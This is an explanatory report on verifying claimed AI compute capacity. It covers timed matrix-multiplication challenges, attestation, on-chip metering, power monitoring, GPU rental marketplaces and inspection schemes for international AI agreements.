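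Quantum computers may not be the only threat. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that, while testing unreleased models, the two AI companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on attestation reports.

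## Can a timed workload or a built-in meter supply the missing quantity?

A timed workload can show that a company claiming to have 1,024 H100s could reach a given computing speed during the test. An attestation report can't show this, because signing one takes almost none of a GPU's capacity. The verifier sends a new computation that only sufficient hardware can finish before a deadline, then checks the answer and the time. A built-in meter would count the operations a chip performed over weeks or months, but current AI chips have no meter that is secure against tampering by their owners.

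### Multiplying two large matrices

A good test uses the same circuits as the work the customer cares about. For AI, that work is mostly multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 per cent of the floating-point operations in large language models.

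The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, and the standard method uses *n* multiplications and about *n* additions for each. For *n* = 32,768, the total is:

2 × 32,768³ ≈ 7.0 × 10¹³ FLOP

At its dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, an SXM H100 needs at least 0.071 seconds, while the PCIe version needs at least 0.093 seconds and an A100 at least 0.23 seconds.

The verifier sends a short random seed, and both sides use an agreed procedure to expand it into the same two matrices, *A* and *B*. This avoids sending the matrices themselves, which take up 2.1 GB each at 16 bits per number. The prover then computes their product, *C*. Because the seed is new each time, the prover can't prepare the answer in advance.

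### Freivalds' check

If the verifier had to repeat the multiplication, it would need as much computing power as the company it was testing. An algorithm that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 avoids this. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, a single column of *n* numbers, and tests whether:

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2*n*² FLOP, and each round of the check requires three such multiplications. Five rounds therefore take about 30*n*², or 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. This is about 1/2,200 of the FLOP needed for the original multiplication, and the fraction shrinks as the matrices get larger.

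In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, while a wrong one has at most a one-half chance of passing each round if the entries of *r* are random zeros and ones. For example, if *C* is wrong in one entry, the error affects *Cr* only when the matching entry of *r* is 1, which happens half the time. After five independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

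That limit describes a prover who gets almost everything right and so saves almost no work. A prover who made up half the columns would almost certainly fail in the first round. The verifier can also draw the entries of *r* from a larger set. For arithmetic in a finite field (a number system with a fixed set of values and no rounding), *Maverick* (2026) gives the error limit as one divided by the number of values. With two billion values, a single round would be enough.

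The verifier must choose *r* after the prover has committed to *C*, because a prover who knew *r* in advance could find *A*(*Br*) with little computation and invent a matrix that passed. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a protected module that checks a GPU's work therefore fixes the claimed product before it draws its secret vectors.

### Rounding, shortcuts and large answers

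GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. The two sides of Freivalds' equation can therefore differ even when the GPU has calculated correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either using exact arithmetic modulo a large prime or accepting small differences.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on hardware benchmarks, sets the permitted difference for 16-bit products at about 0.06 per cent of the largest value in *Cr*. With eight random vectors, it puts the chance of missing a wrong product at 0.4 per cent at most.

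The test's tolerance for rounding error affects how much it proves about speed. An H100 can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a prover could use the 8-bit format to meet a deadline that the GPU would otherwise miss. The tolerance has to be tight enough to reject the larger errors this format produces. Exact modular arithmetic would prevent this cheat, but the GPU's matrix units don't support it directly, so the result would be weaker evidence of speed in AI work.

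A prover could also use a method that needs fewer operations. Strassen's 1969 algorithm replaces eight half-size matrix products with seven, which saves up to an eighth of the multiplications each time the prover applies it. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) therefore measures the prover's work by the time the prover's chosen algorithm takes, and assumes that random matrices offer no further shortcut. The paper cites an algorithm whose work grows as roughly *n*^2.371. That exponent describes growth for very large matrices and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't determine which method is fastest on a GPU at *n* = 32,768. But since methods with fewer operations exist, there is reason to treat 7.0 × 10¹³ as the number of operations the standard method requires, not the number the GPU performed.

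The answer, a 2.1 GB matrix product, also takes about 1.7 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection, 24 times as long as the calculation. The prover can instead send only a hash of the product before the deadline and the full matrix afterwards. This commits the prover to one answer, so the verifier can safely choose *r* after receiving the hash. Alternatively, the verifier's program can run Freivalds' check in a confidential virtual machine on the same server as the GPU and send back only the result. That saves bandwidth, but the verifier then depends on the TEE.

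### Tests on T4 and H100 GPUs

Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge, which they call probes, on single GPUs. They designed the probes for a verifier that trusts neither the server nor the GPU, partly because researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. To see whether a probe could reveal other work on the same GPU, they ran it alone and then alongside language models of different sizes.

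| Probe | GPU | Average time alone | Average time alongside a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s with TinyLlama (2 GB), 51.6 s with Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) |
| Sequential delay function | T4 | 5.13 s | 6.04 s with Llama 2 (12 GB), 6.87 s with TinyLlama, 9.25 s with Qwen2.5-7B |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.26 s | 3.00 s with TinyLlama, 3.80 s with Qwen2.5-7B, 4.69 s with Qwen2.5-72B (48 GB) |
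| Memory residency | H100 | Under a second | More than 350 ms slower if the test data has left the GPU's memory |

The hash puzzle is a trial-and-error search like Douceur's, but each hash needs about a megabyte of memory, so the puzzle occupies memory as well as processor cores. Solving times vary widely because success depends on luck. Over 1,000 puzzles, the average was 18.8 seconds and the median 13.2, so about one honest attempt in 20 would be expected to take more than three times the average. To estimate the GPU's speed to within about 10 per cent, a verifier would need around 100 solutions, or half an hour of testing.

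The sequential delay function gives much steadier times. The GPU repeatedly squares a large number and keeps the remainder after dividing by another. Each step depends on the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain, but the GPU can run hundreds of chains at once. With 256 chains of about a million steps each, the average time was 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. The verifier can check the result from a short proof without repeating the steps.

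This probe runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, not its matrix units. Llama 2 used more memory than Qwen2.5-7B but slowed the probe by only 18 per cent, whereas Qwen2.5-7B slowed it by 80 per cent. Monfared and colleagues attribute such differences to models using different parts of the GPU. A verifier therefore can't convert the slowdown directly into an amount of competing work.

The matrix puzzle exercises the matrix units and is the most relevant to AI capacity. The GPU multiplies pairs of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target, and the verifier checks the winning product with five rounds of Freivalds' algorithm. Running the largest language model on the same H100 raised the average time from 2.26 to 4.69 seconds.

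The published times are too short for the puzzle the paper describes. At the difficulty used, the GPU should need 1,024 products on average, which would take an H100 at least 73 seconds at its peak speed. But the average time without a competing model was 1.32 seconds in one experiment and 2.26 seconds in another. The software presumably does less computation per attempt than the description implies. The slowdowns are still evidence that the probe reacts to competing work, but a verifier couldn't use these results to set a deadline in FLOP/s.

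For the memory test, the verifier places 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory. At unpredictable moments, it requests a hash that depends on scattered parts of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. In 550 measurements on an H100, the fetch added more than 350 milliseconds, compared with a network delay of 25 milliseconds in one of the experiments.

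The 48 GB language model and the test data didn't both fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory, so the response slowed noticeably. Smaller models could fit alongside the data. A pass therefore shows that the operator kept 60 GB free of other work, but the GPU's arithmetic units could still have been busy.

In ten-minute trials with a language model running throughout, the hash, delay and matrix probes ran continuously and noticeably raised average power use, took up memory and slowed the model's output. The memory test ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed, but it occupied 60 GB the whole time.

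Monfared and colleagues derive a statistical test for the hash puzzle but don't apply it to their measurements. They set no formal thresholds for the probes and report no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. The timing distributions look clearly separate in their charts, which compare a few known workloads but don't test an operator trying to hide one.

The probes also don't prevent an operator from sending the challenge to another GPU of the same model. The researchers propose a "fingerprint" based on small rounding differences between GPU models. This could reveal that an A100 had answered for an H100, but all H100s have the same fingerprint. The researchers consider this acceptable for their purposes. However, a timing test wouldn't distinguish the company's own 600 GPUs from the 424 it rented.

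### Combining timing with attestation

Attestation can identify the GPU, which the timing test alone cannot do. In a combined test, the verifier's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. Once the program has linked itself to an attested GPU, it sends the matrix challenge through their encrypted session and records the result with the GPU's device identifier. It then puts a hash of this record and the verifier's seed in the free-form field of the CPU's report.

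If every part works, the verifier has evidence that a particular H100 performed the calculation at a particular speed. The timing shows what the H100's signed identity doesn't, such as whether the operator has lowered the GPU's power limit or given half of the GPU to someone else. The identity prevents the operator from splitting one multiplication across several slower GPUs and presenting them as a single H100.

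Someone with keys extracted from Intel processors can use a laptop to sign reports for servers that don't exist, but the laptop can't multiply large matrices as fast as 1,024 H100s. A timed test therefore still proves that the company could reach real hardware with that combined speed, provided the verifier times the answers and checks the products on its own computer. If a program inside the TEE does the timing and checking instead, the company can forge the measurement that identifies the program and substitute one that reports any speed the company chooses.

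### Deadlines, network delay and clocks

The verifier is safest using its own clock, starting it when it sends the seed and stopping it when the hash of the product arrives. The operator can delay messages, but this only makes the GPU look slower. As long as the operator couldn't predict the seed, manipulating the network can't make the measured time shorter than the calculation.

The verifier still has to allow for network delay. If it adds 0.05 seconds to the deadline for a 0.071-second multiplication, a PCIe H100 with a fast connection could pass as the SXM version. A longer test makes the delay less important. The verifier could require 1,000 multiplications in a row, with each new seed derived from a hash of the previous product. An SXM H100 would need at least 71 seconds, a PCIe version 93 and an A100 226. A network delay of 50 milliseconds would add less than 0.1 per cent to any of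 these times.

The prover would keep the 1,000 products and send a list of their hashes. The verifier could use the list to recreate the inputs to any multiplication, then request a few products at random and check them. If the prover had made up half of the products, ten random checks would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

GPUs don't sustain their peak speed, so the deadline must also allow for that. If the verifier accepts 70 per cent of the SXM version's peak, the deadline becomes 102 seconds, and a PCIe card could pass by running at about 92 per cent of its own peak. The verifier would have to test known GPUs of both kinds under realistic power and cooling before choosing a deadline. It could also use the device identity to distinguish the models, if NVIDIA's model name is precise enough.

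A clock inside the prover's machine is less reliable. A hypervisor can ordinarily make a virtual machine's clock run slow, so that a two-second calculation appears to take one. Intel's SGX offered programs a protected time source, but *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) points out that the reply passes through software that the host controls. The host can delay the reply, so the reading gives only a minimum for the time elapsed. Some systems instead dedicate a processor core to counting in a loop, but this wastes the core, and the developer has to calibrate the count for each type of machine.

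### Testing many GPUs

To measure the whole cluster, the verifier has to challenge all 1,024 GPUs at the same time, because a processor that finishes one test can take another, as Douceur showed. Each GPU gets its own seed. If the company had only 600 GPUs, they would take about 1.7 times as long to do all the work and would miss a reasonable deadline.

The 71-second test would use about 20 GPU-hours across the cluster. Running it daily for a month would use about 600, less than 0.1 per cent of the cluster's 737,280 GPU-hours, but would leave almost all of each day untested. The company could rent the missing GPUs for a few minutes if it knew when the test would happen, or pause another customer's job whenever a challenge arrived. Random timing makes renting harder, and the memory test makes pausing harder because the company would also have to move the other job's data out of the GPU.

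Proofs of useful work could in principle allow constant testing. In *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, the prover adds random noise to the matrices, which makes the calculation unpredictable even if the prover chose the original matrices. The prover gets both the product of the original matrices and a proof that it did the work. However, a GPU isn't available to a new customer while it is proving its speed on someone else's work.

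The verifier can save effort by testing a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the claimed GPUs are false, *n* random tests will find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the 1,024 GPUs are false, 44 tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are false, the verifier has to test about 380 different GPUs for the same chance.

This calculation assumes that a real GPU can't stand in for a false one. Without device identities, a company with only 44 real H100s could pass every 44-GPU test by running it on those 44, whichever GPUs the verifier picked. The company therefore has to submit a list of device identifiers before the verifier chooses the sample, and each response has to come through a session with the chosen GPU. Even then, a sample doesn't show that all 1,024 GPUs can work at once. A verifier could use frequent small samples to look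 for false GPUs and occasional tests of the whole cluster to measure its combined speed.

### Counting work inside a TEE

Researchers tried to use TEEs to meter work before AI compute became a policy question. *REM* (Zhang, Eyal and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the wasteful hash puzzles that secure blockchains such as Bitcoin with useful programs run inside Intel SGX enclaves. Each instruction gave the participant running the program a small chance of winning the right to add the next block. The enclave had to count instructions accurately, since a participant could profit by exaggerating the count.

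Zhang and colleagues counted instructions because they couldn't trust the processor's cycle counter. The operating system could set the counter to any value. The counter also kept running while an enclave was paused, so an operator could run several enclaves and count the same cycles more than once. The researchers' tool rewrote each program to add to a running total at the start of every block of instructions. The program couldn't alter its own code and had to run as a single thread. The researchers used attestation to show that the approved tool had prepared the program. Metering slowed their four test programs by about 5 to 15 per cent.

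They also planned for "broken chips", whose owners had extracted the attestation key and could claim any amount of work. They proposed to estimate the speed of the fastest honest processor and reject blocks from any chip that won implausibly often. In simulations of 60 days, in which the fastest honest processor won one block an hour on average, a cheater initially gained about 127 per cent of that processor's reward. This fell below 110 per cent within 55 blocks, and its theoretical long-run limit was 100.6 per cent. The rule would also reject about 0.6 per cent of honest blocks in the long run.

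A similar rule could stop one stolen H100 key from earning credit for more than one H100's work. But REM limited only how much more work a cheater could claim than an uncompromised chip. A cheater could still claim a full chip's work while doing none, so 424 stolen keys could add 424 nonexistent GPUs. The rule also requires signatures that show when two reports come from the same chip.

*VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to cloud bills. It shows that even if a dishonest cloud provider can't alter the meter, it can inflate a bill by starting extra copies of the customer's program, repeating the same input, crashing and restarting the program, or responding slowly to its requests. The system puts the meter inside the same enclave as the program, where it can detect repeated runs. This slowed programs by an average of 3.6 per cent on SGX hardware.

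Not all of these tricks would mislead someone measuring capacity. If a provider runs the same job ten times, the customer shouldn't pay for ten jobs, but the processor has done ten jobs' worth of work. A slow response makes the job last longer without adding work, so a meter that counts instructions is better evidence of capacity than one that counts hours.

VERICOUNT also assumes that the provider and the customer don't collude, which is sensible for a billing dispute because the provider wants a high bill and the customer wants a low one. A company trying to prove its own capacity can be both provider and customer. It could submit a program designed to produce a high count, so the verifier would have to choose the workload.

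Goltzsche and colleagues made the count easier to compare between machines. Their system translates programs into WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of processor, and counts the WebAssembly instructions inside an SGX enclave. Metering added at most 10 per cent to running time. None of these three systems measures GPU work. A CPU can start a large matrix multiplication with a few instructions, so its instruction count is weak evidence of how many operations the GPU performs.

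### Proposals for meters on AI chips

A meter for AI compute would have to be in or beside the GPU. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe signed reports of the size of a workload or its hours of operation, based on a 2024 workshop with hardware and policy researchers. They list resistance to tampering, privacy and the time needed for large-scale deployment among the open problems. Ansari compares three designs:

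| Design | How it would count | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks across the chip | Each block reduces a usage allowance as the chip works | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | The blocks have no shared protective enclosure |
| A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure | It monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip | Easier to protect physically | One point of failure, and an unknown effect on speed |
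| The GPU's existing performance counters | They already record FLOPs, memory accesses and traffic on the chip's links | Cheapest, because the hardware exists | Firmware can access them, and NVIDIA designed them for debugging |

The security blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes this design, presents it mainly as a way to prevent unauthorised use and treats a verifiable record of the chip's activity as a possible extension.

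Ansari considers the existing counters suitable for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but the weakest option against a determined cheat. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them. NVIDIA's full confidential mode also turns the counters off, so a verifier can't simply add their readings to current attestation reports.

All three designs fall under Ansari's category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If a company started in December 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The 1,024 H100s in the example would never have a meter unless the verifier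 accepted their existing counters as one.

### Measuring power from outside

An electricity meter on the power supply doesn't depend on the chip or its software, and an inspector could install and seal it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from such a meter. Working out the amount of computation from the energy used is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

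Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work could use between *r*low and *r*high joules per operation. An operator can do the work at the low cost and spend the difference on hidden work, because the total energy still looks plausible. In simplified form:

hidden operations ≤ [ (*r*high − *r*low) × declared operations + Δ*E* ] ÷ *r*hidden

Here Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling, idle circuits and other overheads, and *r*hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

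A calculation based on measurements from NVIDIA A100s put the worst-case limit on hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations an operator might declare. It assumes the value most favourable to the cheat in every part of the formula, and a single real schedule might not achieve them all. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 of the capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known operating settings. If the same fractions applied to the example cluster, the company could hide the work of about 420 GPUs with the designed schedule and about 60 under the strictest conditions.

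Power readings are even less useful to a customer who wants at least a certain amount of compute. A company could match the electricity use of 1,024 busy GPUs with a smaller cluster and electric heaters. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the declared work took place and leaving the proof to other methods.

### From a meter reading to available capacity

Even a perfect on-chip meter would record work done, not spare capacity. One SXM H100 can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²¹ dense BF16 operations in 30 days. If its meter recorded 1.0 × 10²¹, the other 61 per cent of its capacity might have been free for a customer, or the GPU might equally have been fully committed to a job that spent much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs. The reading also wouldn't show whether the company had already sold the GPU's time for the next month.

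A meter could help the customer most after the contract begins. It could show how much work the GPUs did each day, so the customer would notice a shortfall before the month was over. To do this, the meter would also have to separate the customer's work from everyone else's.

The reading is also only as reliable as the hardware and software that produce and sign it. If a program in a confidential virtual machine collects the counts, an attack that forges the program's measurement lets the operator report any number. A seller would overstate the count, while a government under a compute limit would understate it. The government could also hide work from a meter that counts only floating-point operations by using 8-bit integers.

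## How has attestation served GPU markets, and could it serve AI agreements?

Marketplaces where strangers rent out GPUs use attestation to confirm that the GPUs are genuine. It suits that purpose, but a renter still needs other evidence that the GPUs are fast and will stay available. In an AI agreement, attestation could help inspectors check the chips that a government declares, but it can't reveal chips that the government hides.

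### How marketplaces check a stranger's GPUs

On a decentralised marketplace, anyone with spare GPUs can offer them for rent, and the buyer may never learn who owns them. A seller can earn more by listing a cheap card as an H100 or by listing the same GPU several times. If the marketplace also rewards sellers for taking part, they can profit from GPUs that don't exist.

Akash Network has relied on independent auditors who check sellers' hardware by hand. *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, an Akash proposal first drafted in 2024, explains that this is becoming difficult as the network grows. Verification will matter more once software pays out rewards automatically, because nobody will be there to question a suspicious claim. Under the proposal, the CPU and GPU would attest to their own identity, and a policy could admit only approved models with current firmware.

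Akash planned to set up a suitable GPU server, find the right start-up settings and confirm by hand that attestation worked for the whole machine. The estimated completion date was May 2026. The proposal lists only the H100 and H200 as suitable GPUs, so auditors would presumably still have to check other cards.

Customers of io.net, another marketplace, can run the check themselves. They rent confidential virtual machines with H200s and run NVIDIA's attestation software inside them. The check takes about 30 seconds and can run while the GPUs are doing other work, so a pass isn't evidence that they are idle. The customer needs to attest the virtual machine too, because the operator of an ordinary virtual machine could change what the software displays.

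Chutes runs AI workloads on servers owned by independent operators and checks each server at three points, as Agar describes in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. When a server starts, a small measured program sends Chutes an attestation report and requests the passphrase to the server's encrypted disk. Chutes releases the passphrase only if the measurements are correct, so a modified system can't get past this stage. Chutes attests the server again when its owner adds it to the network. After that, every job requires proof that it is running in the intended virtual machine with the intended GPUs.

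Chutes also publishes its source code, the measurements it accepts and the GPU configuration it expects for each type of server. Customers can fetch the current CPU and GPU evidence and compare it with these values. But when Agar wrote the post, Chutes was still working on reproducible builds, so customers couldn't yet confirm that the measured program was built from the published code.

Agar also writes that the servers' owners can't access customers' data because the hardware isolates it. That claim is reasonable for software-only attacks, but the owners have physical access to the servers. An owner who used the TEE.fail attack could get paid for a server that didn't contain a GPU.

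### What a buyer can still lose

Every attestation report can be valid even when a buyer gets less computing than they paid for. Suppose a buyer pays for eight H100s for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours, and all eight pass attestation. If the owner lowers the power limit and the GPUs run at 70 per cent of their expected speed, the buyer gets only as much work as 4,032 GPU-hours should provide. If the server instead goes offline permanently after 20 days, the buyer loses the remaining 1,920 GPU-hours and any work not backed up.

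Genuine GPUs can also be unsuitable for the job. Some servers on Chutes contain several RTX PRO 6000 cards without NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In confidential mode, data moving between cards has to pass through an encrypted buffer in the server's memory. Agar found that this delay made splitting a model across the cards too slow to be usable. The cards can still work on separate tasks, but each model has to fit in the memory of a single card. A buyer who added up the memory of eight attested cards would greatly overestimate how large a model the server could run.

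Performance tests, such as LooPIN's random tests, are therefore a natural addition to attestation. The buyer has to repeat them because an owner could pass once and then lower the GPU's power limit.

Neither kind of check can make a seller stay online. Akash has a separate proposal to notify users when a seller plans to go offline or has an outage. A buyer can also limit losses by paying only for completed work or requiring a deposit from the seller.

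### Declared chips and hidden chips

Under an AI agreement, governments might have to declare their large AI clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared chips exist and do only the declared work. They would also have to look for undeclared chips, which a marketplace rarely has to do because its sellers want all their GPUs counted.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts and reviewed earlier proposals, focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide inspectors' work into four parts: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. A government that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared clusters but only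 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a careful violator would build a hidden cluster and face about a 20 per cent chance of being caught, however good the attestation was.

The check on known clusters depends on compute accounting. Inspectors estimate the total computing a cluster did, compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed, and investigate the difference. They can rerun random parts of the declared jobs on computers they trust to check that the jobs are real. They can also look for jobs that took longer than they should have, or chips that used more power than the declared work required.

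A government that declares a cluster of 1,024 H100s, all busy for 30 days, has declared 737,280 GPU-hours. If inspectors calculate that the declared training run needed 650,000, then 87,280 GPU-hours remain unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden work. Crashes and restarts could also explain the difference, so inspectors would have to allow for some discrepancy, and a violator could hide work within that allowance.

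Even a small tolerance could let an operator divert enough GPUs to exceed a treaty limit. Gloria Z describes a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Diverting 1 per cent of them would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in about 100 days. More exactly, it would take 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Power meters alone couldn't reliably detect this, since even the strictest limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated was about 6 per cent.

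### Where attestation fits

Attestation could make the accounting more precise if chips recorded what they did. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, each chip would sign a certificate identifying the code and data it used to produce a result. The chip would start only system software that produced these certificates, so the operator couldn't leave a job out of the record. This start-up protection would have to be permanent, or at least show signs if someone had turned it off.

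Current attestation reports don't provide such a record. Gloria Z also points out that an inspector can approve one virtual machine while the operator starts a second, unmonitored one. The two are isolated from each other, so the approved machine can't report the other. Inspectors would have to require every chip in the building to run the approved software all the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has used attestation on a small scale, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Confidential computing protected both the model and the safety tests. But the pilot concerned what a model could do and didn't require anyone to account for a whole cluster.

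Other tools cover parts of the problem that attestation can't:

| Tool | Do the declared chips exist? | Do they do only the declared work? | Are there hidden chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, for chips that respond, if their keys are secure | Only if trusted software records every job | No evidence |
| Chip registry with spot checks | Yes, for the chips that inspectors check | No evidence | Shows which chips are missing, if the records are complete |
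| Power measurement | Supports a rough estimate | Reveals large differences | Little evidence without a suspected site |
| Network monitoring | Little evidence | Reveals traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | No evidence beyond the monitored site |
| Inspections | Yes | Little evidence between visits | Yes, if inspectors know where to look |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

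To detect hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would check that each sampled chip was in the right place and had the right owner. Tracking would be hard to start for chips that companies already own. Inspecting suspicious buildings is a weaker check, because a government can hide a data centre underground or spread a training run across many small sites.

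Some of these tools also interfere with each other. A device that monitors network traffic is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. Confidential mode encrypts much of the traffic inside a server, so using both attestation and network monitoring there would require a way to share the keys without exposing the operator's data.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for attestation between rival governments. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024, and note that NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues don't rule out attestation, but they recommend using several independent methods so that a failure in one doesn't defeat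 the whole system.

### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Ansari compares attestation with the alternatives more systematically. He lists 20 ways in which hardware could support AI rules: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rates each as deployable now, deployable in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. He based the ratings on his own judgement of the published literature and did not formally survey experts.

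These ratings matter most to a capacity claim:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Takes a lot of staff and can't be continuous |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure identification of chips needs more research |
| Location from signal delay | Near-term in software | Someone could build equipment to deceive it |
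| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial TEEs, research needed against governments | Chip makers designed it for cloud customers, not for an owner who attacks the chip |
| Attestation of AI workloads | Research needed | Training runs span hundreds or thousands of GPUs |
| On-chip metering | Research needed | Nobody has built a working prototype |

Ansari considers attestation of AI workloads a good fit for domestic regulation and self-regulation by companies. For an agreement between two countries, he favours remote attestation alongside location tracking and export controls. His core list for a multilateral treaty includes metering, proofs of how a model was trained, sealed monitoring processors, inspections, hardware off-switches and control of the supply chain, but neither form of attestation. Most of the listed measures still need years of research.

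His assessment of workload attestation is partly out of date. He writes that confidential GPUs don't yet support multi-GPU jobs, but NVIDIA and Agar both describe virtual machines with eight GPUs. The wider objection still applies, because a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would need 128 such machines and evidence about the network that connects them.

Ansari's case for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware depends on whether the attacker is a company, a well-funded non-government group, or a government. Making cheating cost more than compliance is enough to deter the first two. A government can afford to cut open a chip and alter its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. If each attack left signs that an inspector could find, the government would also risk exposure every time. He considers a backdoor added during design or manufacturing more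 dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

The argument is persuasive for attacks that damage the chip, but less so for TEE.fail, which a company could afford to repeat on server after server and leave little for an inspector to find. Making the chip tamper-evident would not be enough, because the attack happens on the wires to the memory.

### Should an agreement depend on trusted chips?

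Gloria Z argues in an essay for building on commercial confidential computing. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to keep users' data private from the company running the service. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks an attestation report and compares the running program with a published one. An inspector could make almost the same check. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for much of the verification system, and inspectors wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

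Attestation would also protect privacy, because the approved program could apply safety filters and record how much computing each job used without showing anyone the users' conversations. Gloria Z worries that governments will otherwise present mass surveillance as necessary for AI safety.

She expects years of attacks and repairs to make TEEs more trustworthy, but concedes that commercial demand will improve them only up to a point. A company gains little by protecting its service from a foreign government, and it may neglect updates and revoked keys when they become inconvenient. She also has no settled answer to the problem of chip makers controlling the keys.

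*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper that MIRI also published, starts from that problem and proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the system's central component, network taps on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre.

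The system would work as follows:

1. An optical splitter copies the light in each cable to a tap. The splitter contains no software, so both sides can inspect it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data and can check that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility inside the data centre.
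4. Each side uses its own computers there to repeat the declared calculation. The facility releases only a short, agreed result, and both sides compare their answers.

The operator can't change the data after the tap has hashed it without causing a mismatch. The inspectors can repeat the work even on AI chips they don't trust, by giving them the inputs but not the operator's declared result, so that a chip rigged to fake a match has no result to copy.

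Random checks reduce the number of records inspectors need to examine. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no false ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion.

Cankaya's main argument against trusted chips comes from nuclear arms control. Researchers spent about 30 years trying to build electronic equipment that rival governments could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Publishing a chip's design, as Gloria Z recommends, doesn't solve this problem, because researchers have shown that a factory can add a backdoor without changing the chip's visible layout. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a commentary on the proposal, adds that rivals can agree to physical inspections even when they would never agree on a chip.

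Supporters of commercial TEEs can reply that taps need extensive access. The inspectors' equipment must sit inside the other side's data centres, protected by cameras or guards, and both sides must ensure that no data leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. To repeat a calculation exactly, the operator must also record details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Monitoring a training run is harder still. Baker and colleagues note that tapping all the traffic between AI chips would mean redesigning hardware next to them or in the same package.

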